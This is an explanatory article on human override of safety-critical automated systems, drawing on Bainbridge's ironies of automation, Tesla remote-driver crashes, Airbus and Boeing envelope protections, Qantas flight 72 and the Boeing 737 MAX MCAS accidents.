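# Human override and control of safety-critical autonomous systems

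## What it means for a person to override a machine

A person overrides an automatic system by stopping it, or by cancelling or replacing what it is doing. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot overrides it, and so does a passenger who pulls the emergency stop lever in a driverless shuttle. Who should have this power, and when, matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people or damage property. The usual examples are aircraft, factory robots, weapons and road vehicles.

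A common principle in debates about safety-critical autonomous systems is that human safety should not depend entirely on computer control that nobody can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross came close to stating this principle in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study of weapons that drew on experience with civilian machines. For autonomous weapons, the study treats a human supervisor who can intervene and switch the system off as an absolute minimum.

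An override is the power to take a task back after delegating it to a machine. This goes beyond the demand that people should choose what to delegate, which is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about that demand. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, found it unclear what violating it would mean, since people have in some sense delegated everything that an AI system does.

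### The argument and the main objection

Somebody should be able to overrule the machine because its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet, and because sensors and software fail. A person on the spot may notice something that the sensors miss or the software misreads.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) compares road vehicles with automatic trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway. Barriers keep people off the tracks and signals govern the traffic, so the railway's engineers can describe its surroundings fairly completely, which nobody can do for a city street. The goal of a road journey is also vague. A person told to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, but the developers of an automatic system have to settle them beforehand or leave them to the software. McDermid and colleagues also think it unrealistic to assume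 that a system will always stay within the conditions its developers had in mind.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving from the engineering society SAE International, gives the example of a suspension part that breaks without any sensor monitoring it. A person in the driver's seat may feel that something is wrong.

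The claim that people notice more than machines is the one that technical progress is most likely to weaken. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that image-recognition software doesn't understand meaning or context and so makes mistakes that no human would. In 2024, McDermid and colleagues still ranked the lack of contextual understanding as the most fundamental safety problem of autonomy. But perception software keeps improving, and the case for an override would be weaker if it relied only on people noticing more.

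The conclusion also depends on the premise that the person who overrules the machine will do more good than harm. The main objection to the principle is that this is often false. People are slow and inattentive, and sometimes they are wrong. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told Conn that people are not quick enough for events such as those in algorithmic trading. John Havens of the engineering body IEEE told her that the most dangerous arrangement is a person sitting beside a system that works 99% of the time, because people stop paying attention and then struggle to refocus. The ICRC cites air defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before their human supervisors could switch them off.

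In those cases the override came too late or not at all, but an override can also cause the accident. In Austin, Texas, in July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote worker took control, accelerated, turned left and drove the car over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The automated system had failed to move the car, and the danger began when the remote worker took over. In January 2026 another remote worker took over a Tesla and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, the first of 22 incident reports in which Tesla listed the driver as remote. These three minor collisions show that a remote driver can make matters worse, but not how often, because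 crash reports do not include the takeovers that ended well.

An override that sometimes causes accidents is still worth having if it prevents more than it causes. Whether it does depends on who can use it and exactly what it lets them do.

### Four powers and who holds them

People use "override" for at least four different powers: stopping the machine, taking over its task, vetoing one of its actions, and restricting where or when it may run. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates several of them with a car that parks itself. The driver might halt the car until a group of preschoolers has passed, or park it herself because it is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. She might also let the car park itself but make it change direction sooner, for this one manoeuvre.

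Stopping a machine requires less knowledge than other kinds of override, so a designer can let almost anyone do it. Civilian machines that do safety-critical work generally have what the ICRC calls a "big red button". In a driverless vehicle without a steering wheel, a passenger may have an emergency stop lever. Pulling the lever makes the vehicle stop, but the automatic system controls where, either in a safe place, such as an adjacent shoulder, or in the vehicle's path. Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops on a busy highway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

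Taking over requires skill as well as access to the controls. Pilots and ordinary drivers can take over, as can safety drivers, who monitor the automatic system in test vehicles and step in when needed. Where a company permits remote driving, a worker can also steer and brake the vehicle from afar. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must also give first responders access to a manual override.

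Designers may withhold or delay a takeover. According to SAE International, a highly automated car on a tight curve might release the steering only gradually, as the driver shows that they are in control. A car in a close convoy might leave the convoy before handing over control, since a human driver may not be able to keep such small gaps safely. A manufacturer may also rule out takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. Airline pilots and aircraft makers have long disagreed about who should have final authority.

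A veto cancels one decision and leaves the machine running. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator rejects an AI system's warning that a pump needs replacing. The nearest equivalent on the road is remote assistance, in which a distant person sends advice or confirmation while the vehicle keeps driving itself. If a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant might look through the cameras, see an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The assistant overturns the decision to stop without operating the steering or the brakes. This works because the car is standing still and the decision can wait. Herrmann estimates that a driver in motion adjusts the controls every 100 to 500 milliseconds, which is too often for anyone to approve or reject each adjustment.

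The power to restrict an autonomous system belongs mostly to institutions. The company chooses the operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its system is designed to work. A regulator can narrow that domain. In April 2026 the California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, gained the power to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its vehicles run, when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials in the state can declare a zone closed to driverless vehicles, and within two minutes of receiving the message, companies must direct their fleets to leave. Police officers can cite a company for a moving violation by one of its vehicles, but a citation is a penalty after the event and does not override the vehicle.

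People who hold this last power do not need quick reflexes, and their decisions can cover a whole fleet. But they cannot act in time to help a pedestrian whom a car still has not detected two seconds before impact.

### Awareness, time and a means to intervene

The ICRC says that an operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening to override a system successfully during operation. The mechanism can be physical controls or, for a distant operator, a permanent communication link. An operator who has not been following events needs more time, because they spend the first few seconds working out what is happening.

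The ICRC warns that a person may meet all three conditions and still fail. Operators come to trust the machine too much, and some shift moral responsibility onto it. Intervening at once is also sometimes more dangerous than waiting. For example, switching from autopilot to manual flight can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the aircraft's current state.

Other lists add conditions that this one lacks. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid names time, knowledge and skills, and says the knowledge should come from outside the system. An operator who knows only what the machine displays will tend to click "OK" to whatever it proposes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes authority and willingness to act. These additions matter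 in companies with remote staff, where a worker may have a clear view, ample time and a working link but lack permission to do anything.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation tends to erode these conditions. The classic explanation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In her argument, a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

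Taking over is hard for someone who rarely does it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the process by then. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has to do so with minimal information.

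Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also has what Bainbridge called the impossible task of checking the computer's decisions as it makes them, when the computer was installed to decide faster and use more information than a person can. The final irony she described is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

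Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and its half-hour limit on sustained attention applies to scenes where almost nothing changes. A safety driver on a busy street has plenty to look at, but has little to correct if the car seldom errs. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively after the automation had performed acceptably for a long time.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" keeps a role for human operators. It recommends that they control the system by hand for part of every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. It also recommends automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should do it automatically. Failures that unfold within a few seconds leave no role for an operator, so the response must be automatic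 and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. On this reasoning, human override does not work for the fastest emergencies, and the decision people make instead is whether to build the plant in the first place.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper in the same tradition, objects to treating human variability only as a liability, arguing that few of the usual safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. This is close to the original reason for wanting a person present.

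### Levels of automation and the safety case

The SAE International levels of driving automation sort systems by how much they leave to a person. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives with varying degrees of assistance and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that make up an automated driving system do all of the driving while the system is switched on and within stated conditions. A Level 3 system still relies on a person to take over when it issues a request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, but only inside its operating domain, such as one city centre or freeways in fair weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits and can drive on any road that a typically skilled driver could manage.

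The manufacturer assigns the automation level according to what it intends the system to do, and no test can determine it. A prototype with a safety driver at the wheel can therefore count as Level 4. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still defined as ready to take over.

Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly at Level 3, where the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the driver to take over. A road is easier to take in than a process plant, but several seconds is much less than the quarter of an hour that the operators she described gave themselves.

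Level 4 removes the need for that handover. When the vehicle cannot continue its trip, the system brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or it may simply halt in its lane, so the stopping place is not always a good one. McDermid observes in the University of York article that a car may need a few tens of seconds to reach such a state, while a ship might need several days to get to port.

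McDermid argues that if nobody can intervene in time, people have to exercise control beforehand by deciding whether the system may operate, and that the less an operator can do later, the better the evidence for that decision needs to be. This evidence is usually presented in a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. California's 2026 rules require a safety case from any company that wants to deploy driverless vehicles commercially. The company must also test its vehicles for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and at least 50,000 miles without one. For heavy vehicles, each minimum is 500,000 miles.

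## Airliners with limits pilots can and cannot exceed

Since 1988, Airbus has sold airliners whose computers will not let the pilot exceed certain limits. Boeing's computers resist at similar limits but let the pilot override them. An override ought to work better in a cockpit than almost anywhere else, because airline pilots train for emergencies and sit at the controls throughout the flight. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, compared the two designs for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, and argued that pilots should always have an override. Rogers, an A320 captain, chaired the union committee behind the report and flew aircraft of both designs for it.

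### How fly-by-wire divides authority

In a conventional airliner, mechanical and hydraulic links connect the pilot's control column to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's control movements, work out how far each surface should move, and send electrical signals to the actuators that move it.

Since every command passes through the computers, they can also check it against the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft stays controllable and intact. Much of the dispute concerns angle of attack and load. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Load is the ratio of lift to weight, expressed in g. It is 1 g in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up. Airliners have a design limit of 2.5 g, and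 US rules require the structure to withstand 50% more, about 3.8 g, without failing.

Airbus uses hard limits. In the A330-200 that the union tested, a pilot could not pull more than 2.5 g with the flaps up or 2.0 g with them extended, bank beyond 67°, or raise the nose above 30°. The pilot also could not stall the aircraft, however far back they held the sidestick. According to Airbus, these protections keep working after any single failure, but some or all may be lost after certain combinations of failures. Pilots had no approved way to switch them off.

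Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which pilots can exceed. The control column becomes heavier as the pilot nears a limit, and warnings sound and light up, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall or overstress the aircraft. The pilot can also remove all the limits with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, which disconnects the primary flight computers and sends the pilot's inputs directly to the control surfaces.

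Hardware may explain part of the difference. The 777 has a full-sized control column, while Airbus pilots fly with a small sidestick. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, suggesting that rising resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance. If so, Airbus may have had little choice but to set limits that pilots cannot exceed.

### The union's case for an override

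Under a US federal rule, FAR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. Rogers discusses a question raised by Charles Billings, a researcher on cockpit automation, about whether a pilot whose commands are subject to software limits still has full authority to avoid a collision. The captain is responsible for the outcome of an emergency even though a designer set the limits on the captain's commands years earlier.

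The rule that gives pilots final authority over a flight does not settle how to build the aircraft, because that authority need not include the power to break the wings. Rogers concedes that pilot authority does not necessarily extend to endangering the structure. This is in tension with his later demand that a pilot about to hit the ground be free to overstress the aircraft.

His stronger argument is the practical one that a limit meant to prevent a pilot's error may introduce a designer's error instead. For example, General Dynamics gave the F-16 fighter hard limits without predicting a deep stall that pilots later encountered in flight. The software did not allow enough control movement to recover, and the pilot's last option was to eject. The aircraft later received a manual override. The designers of the Airbus A300 assumed that it would never roll faster than a certain rate, and made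 the display system reset if it did. During one upset, the pilots temporarily lost all their cockpit displays.

Rogers's main airline example is a Lufthansa A320 that landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, in heavy rain and with a strong tailwind. The crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because of reported wind shear. The right main wheels touched the runway 770 m from its start, and the left ones 9 seconds and 755 m later. The A320's logic locked out reverse thrust until the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed. It also held back the ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wing's lift, until both shock absorbers were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. These limits were meant to stop pilots from deploying the devices in the air by mistake.

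The pilot moved the reverser levers to full about 5 seconds before the left wheels registered contact. The aircraft covered roughly 410 m in that time. It ran off the end of the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and 2 of the 70 people on board died.

Official investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, since the crew could still have abandoned the landing, but also said that the design had limited their use of the brakes. They recommended studying whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the aircraft's logic. A later modification lets the spoilers extend slightly when only one side senses weight, which presses the aircraft onto the runway, but it did not include an override. An override might have given the crew several more seconds of braking, but it would not have corrected a fast touchdown far down a wet runway.

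Some limits are caps on engine thrust, usually set to save fuel and reduce engine wear rather than to protect the aircraft. At least one airline capped its A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust per engine, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. In simulated take-offs into wind shear with the autopilot flying, a 777 lost an average of 380 ft of altitude with 74,000-pound engines and 200 ft with 90,000-pound ones. Rogers prefers the design of the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, which lets pilots push the throttles through a stop to get emergency thrust. He acknowledges that more thrust can make some aircraft harder to control. Even so, an override is easy to justify when the limit exists mainly to save money.

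Rogers also warned about faulty sensors. Boeing's head of flight test had told him about a lightning strike that welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place, causing false stall warnings. Rogers wrote that a pilot who cannot override a system acting on such data may lose control of the aircraft.

### How much height extra load can save

Rogers cites China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with conventional controls, as an emergency in which pilots might need more than 2.5 g. On 19 February 1985 it was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 ft when an outboard engine lost power. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US federal investigation, describes how the autopilot, which could not move the rudder, countered the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further and further until it reached its limit. The captain applied no rudder either. By the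 time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was banking steeply.

The 747 rolled over and dived into cloud with its nose almost 70° below the horizon, and the pilots no longer knew which way up they were. The flight recorder registered peaks of 4.8 g at about 30,500 ft and 5.1 g at about 19,000 ft. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at around 11,000 ft and he could see the horizon. The dive tore away large parts of the horizontal tail, but only 2 of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

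The airliner survived 5 g but may not have needed to pull that much, because both peaks came while the captain was still disoriented, thousands of feet above the height at which he regained control. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot had masked the problem, a danger Bainbridge had warned of two years earlier.

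John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, responded to the case differently in Aviation Today. He said an Airbus A340's autopilot would have reacted to the falling airspeed by descending to gain speed instead of holding altitude, so the upset would not have developed. Airbus aimed to keep aircraft out of situations where a pilot needs more than 2.5 g.

A simple formula shows what the extra load is worth. When an aircraft pulls *n* g, about 1 g of the lift balances its weight and the rest bends its path upwards, with an acceleration of roughly *g*(*n* − 1). At speed *V* the path is an arc of radius *V*²/(*g*(*n* − 1)). In levelling off from a descent at angle γ, the aircraft therefore loses a height of about

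*h* ≈ *V*²(1 − cos γ) / (*g*(*n* − 1)).

An aircraft descending at 10° and 150 m/s (about 290 knots) loses about 23 m while levelling off at 2.5 g and about 14 m at 3.5 g, so the additional 1 g saves about 9 m. The formula ignores the time taken to build up the load, and the aircraft sinks 26 m in every second before its path starts to curve. A pilot who hesitates for half a second therefore loses about 13 m, which is more than the additional 1 g would save.

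A 2.5 g limit matters more in a steep dive. At 60° and the same speed, the formula gives a height loss of about 765 m at 2.5 g and 460 m at 3.5 g. It overstates both figures at this angle, but a more exact calculation still gives a difference of over 200 m. Rogers describes a simulated upset in a Boeing 727 in which the pilot pulled 3.5 to 4 g, lost more than 5,000 ft and levelled off less than 5,000 ft above the ground; a 2.5 g limit would have left much less room to recover.

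How far a pilot could safely exceed the load limit is uncertain. Rogers calculated that an A320 weighing 130,000 pounds near the end of a flight might withstand 4.9 g, because the structure has to hold 3.8 g at the maximum take-off weight of 169,750 pounds. But the rules require only 3.8 g at any fuel load, and a senior Airbus engineer told him that no engineering analysis supported the higher figure. Rogers replied that a crash would damage the airframe more than overloading it would.

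### The union's flight test

The committee flew a 777-300 at Boeing's test centre in Seattle and an A330-200 at Airbus's in Toulouse, after practising in simulators. It tested the terrain escape manoeuvre, which is used when a crew in full control of a working aircraft is about to fly it into the ground. Each run began at a safe height, in a descent of 1,500 ft a minute. The pilot then applied full thrust and pulled up, either smoothly, at a target of 3° a second (the industry standard for conventional airliners), or much harder. In the A330 the hard pull meant holding the stick fully back, as Airbus recommended.

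| Aircraft and starting speed | Rate of pull | Load | Time below starting height | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 7.8 s | 75 ft |
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | 6.0°/s (stick fully back) | 1.44 g | 5.3 s | 35 ft |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 5.7 s | 68 ft |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 5.5°/s (stick fully back) | 1.83 g | 3.4 s | 40 ft |
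| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 5.7 s | 50 ft |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 4.8 s | 67 ft |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 4.7 s | 80 ft |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 3.1 s | 60 ft |

The heights lost for the A330 with landing flaps come from Rogers's text and graph; his summary table lists different figures, 82 and 52 ft. The aircraft also differed in weight and, with the flaps up, in speed, so comparisons between the makes are rough.

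In the A330, the full pull was better in both configurations. With landing flaps, it had taken the aircraft 115 ft above its starting height by the time the smooth pull regained that height. In the 777, a hard pull lost 20 ft less height than a smooth one with the flaps up. With landing flaps it lost 17 ft more, although the aircraft still got back to its starting height sooner. In one 777 run, the pilot raised the nose to 30° at 7.6° a second and set off the stall warning. The aircraft gained 900 ft and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots and full thrust.

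Rogers found no distinct advantage for the soft limits when pilots made a set control movement and let the aircraft respond. When pilots aimed for a target and corrected as they went, they reached it sooner and more consistently in the A330. An A330 pilot could hold the stick back and let the computers regulate the angle of attack or the load, which required no special training. In the 777, hard pulls often carried the nose 2° or 3° past the target. Consistency matters a great deal to airlines because their procedures have to work for all their pilots, including one startled by a terrain warning at night.

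The result is somewhat more credible because it went against the union's own preference, but the evidence on consistency is weak. The test cards list the escape runs in both aircraft, ten in the A330 and seven in the 777, under Rogers's name, so the flight data cannot be used to measure how much pilots differ. All the A330 evaluators were also qualified on the A320, which has similar controls, but none was qualified on the 777.

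The test also did not address the main argument for an override. No recorded run went beyond 2.25 g, so the pilots never used the extra load that a hard limit would have prevented. The test compared how easily a pilot can get good performance inside the limits, and the Airbus design did well on that measure.

The evaluators still preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, based on the premise that pilots may meet situations the designers did not foresee. His committee's ideal was hard limits that make full performance easy to reach, plus a switch that lets the pilot exceed them. The test also led United Airlines to change its procedure for Airbus crews. Until then, no US operator had followed Airbus's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent.

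### Qantas flight 72

Nine years after Rogers's warning about sensors, false data caused an A330's own protections to endanger it. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), covers a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. At 37,000 ft, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, to other systems. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over amid repeated false stall and overspeed warnings.

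Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. ATSB investigators found that the captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about 2 seconds. It lost 690 ft before he recovered from the pitch-down. The recorded vertical acceleration reached −0.80 g, enough to throw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first, and again the sidestick had no effect for at least 2 seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

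To guard against a faulty unit, the flight control computers compared three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but a second one 1.2 seconds later could get through. The computers then responded as though the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

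Reviews, simulations and tests during development had missed the flaw. But the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate within the certification rules for a failure this severe. It also thought a worse outcome very unlikely. False angle-of-attack data later caused the Boeing 737 MAX to pitch down as well, with far worse results.

Qantas 72 is the clearest example of a hard limit wrongly taking control from a pilot, but it is weaker evidence for an override switch. The false command lasted less than 2 seconds and people were hurt almost immediately, so no captain could have worked out what was happening and found a switch in time. A switch might have prevented the second pitch-down if the crew had realised that the protections were to blame, but they faced a scrolling list of fault messages and alarms they could not silence. Airbus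 issued a procedure for crews who met the same fault, then redesigned the software to prevent a recurrence.

### Airbus's reply and the accident record

Rogers's proposed remedy was a switch on the sidestick, according to Aviation Today. One press would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g, and a second would raise it to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that another half g could stall an aircraft that was already close to stalling. He also said that pilots would need training to use the switch, and that there was no data to base the training on. Few pilots experience close to 2.5 g, even in training. Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, but he thought it more important to prevent the accidents that kill the most people, which are loss of control and flying a working aircraft into the ground.

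He compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which take over part of the braking and stop a vehicle better than a person can. Rogers replied that pilots can switch the anti-skid off. Lauber's point about training data is good, but simulators could supply some of the data, and 777 pilots already fly without a hard limit on load.

Airbus also points to its *Accident Rates*, which puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% lower for fourth-generation airliners, which have fly-by-wire and envelope protection, than for the third generation. Fourth-generation airliners had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the preceding decade.

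These figures are good evidence that protecting the envelope saves lives, because the difference is large and appears in the type of accident that the protections are meant to prevent. It is harder to say how much of the difference the protections explain, because newer aircraft also have other improvements and may fly for different airlines on different routes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) has a chapter on the growth of safety culture as well as one on technology.

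The figures are almost no help in deciding whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits. Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection, so the fourth generation includes both soft and hard limits. Dividing it by manufacturer would not help much, since neither group had a fatal loss-of-control accident in the past decade. Such accidents are now rare in any generation, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that the airline industry had none in 2025. Comparing non-fatal upsets, such as Qantas 72, might reveal more.

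## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that came too late

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false data from an angle-of-attack sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. Unlike the captain of Qantas 72, both crews had a working override, a pair of switches that disconnected the function. The first crew never used the switches. The second crew used them about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, but by then could not reverse its effects by hand.

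### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a set threshold. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

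MCAS worked by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller panels at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser tilts too far nose-down, the pilots have to pull hard just to stay level, and eventually the elevators can no longer counteract the stabiliser.

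In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6°. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°, as congressional investigators recount in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At 0.27° per second, a full activation took

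2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds.

At the same rate, the old limit would have stopped the movement after about 2.2 seconds. Raising the limit made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. A pilot who stepped in after 4 seconds would face about 1.1° of unwanted movement, and one who took 10 seconds would face the full 2.5°.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again 5 seconds after they let go. If a pilot restored only *r* degrees after each full 2.5-degree activation, the stabiliser would be *n*(2.5 − *r*) degrees out of place after *n* activations.

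The lasting remedy was the pair of cut-out switches between the pilots, which disconnected the electric trim motor. Using them also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that was easier to override. On the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker, it took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and had limited power. A pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the controls, the natural response when the nose drops.

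### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It read about 20° too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall from take-off to landing, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS activated several times, and the crew trimmed against it. The House committee credits a third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, with recognising what was happening and telling the crew what to do. The captain used the cut-out switches to cut power to the electric trim, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

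The override worked on that flight, with the help of an extra pilot who was free to watch. The crew had also been using electric trim to counter MCAS, so they probably had little left to correct by hand. But the captain's maintenance report did not mention the shaking column or the use of the switches.

A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air 610. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. In the six minutes after they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times, and the crew overrode it for only a few seconds at a time. NTSB investigators found that the crew countered every activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people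 on board.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. The timeline below follows EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. One unit of trim is one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

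| Seconds after MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | First activation | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 22 | Second activation begins | falling from 2.3 units |
| 28–37 | Captain trims nose-up, stopping the second activation early | back to 2.3 units |
| about 38 | Crew uses the cut-out switches | 2.3 units |
| 43 | Third activation has no effect | 2.3 units |
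| 107–116 | First officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working | no recorded correction |
| about 191 | Electric trim is back on; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 units |
| 201–206 | Fourth activation | 2.3 to 1.0 units |
| 224 | Recordings end | |

The switches worked, and MCAS's third activation did not move the stabiliser. But they left it 2.3 units below where it had been when MCAS first activated. While trim power was off, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both men pulled and sank when only one did.

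The wheel was hard to turn because air was pressing on a badly trimmed tail at high speed. These loads grow roughly with the square of airspeed. The right-hand display, unaffected by the bad sensor, showed 267 knots when MCAS first acted and 332 knots when the crew cut power to the electric trim, so the load had grown by about 55%. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the speed later passed 360 knots.

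More electric trim before the cut-out would have helped. The captain had recovered roughly 1.9 units in 9 seconds, so another 11 seconds at that rate would have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units. He stopped trimming when the ground-proximity warnings stopped. About two and a half minutes later, unable to trim by hand, the crew restored power to the electric trim. MCAS acted again 5 seconds after their last brief trim input, and the aircraft dived into a field at about 500 knots.

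### The pilot as a safety component

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It rated the hazard as "major", meaning that it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control, but would not normally destroy the aircraft. In giving this rating, Boeing assumed that the crew would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, immediately trim against it and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with the cut-out switches. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would deal with a runaway within four seconds.

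Boeing did not rate the hazard as severe enough to require a second sensor, because it expected the pilot to make up for a failure of the first. The safety argument therefore depended partly on the pilot's reaction time, although nobody had to show how reliable that was.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on it. If the fault occurs λ times per flight hour and crews fail to control it with probability *p*, the rate of crashes is λ*p*. Certification engineers usually accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. A fault that only just met the first target would meet the second only if

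*p* ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴,

or one failed response in 10,000. Two crashes would fit that figure only if some 20,000 crews had met the fault.

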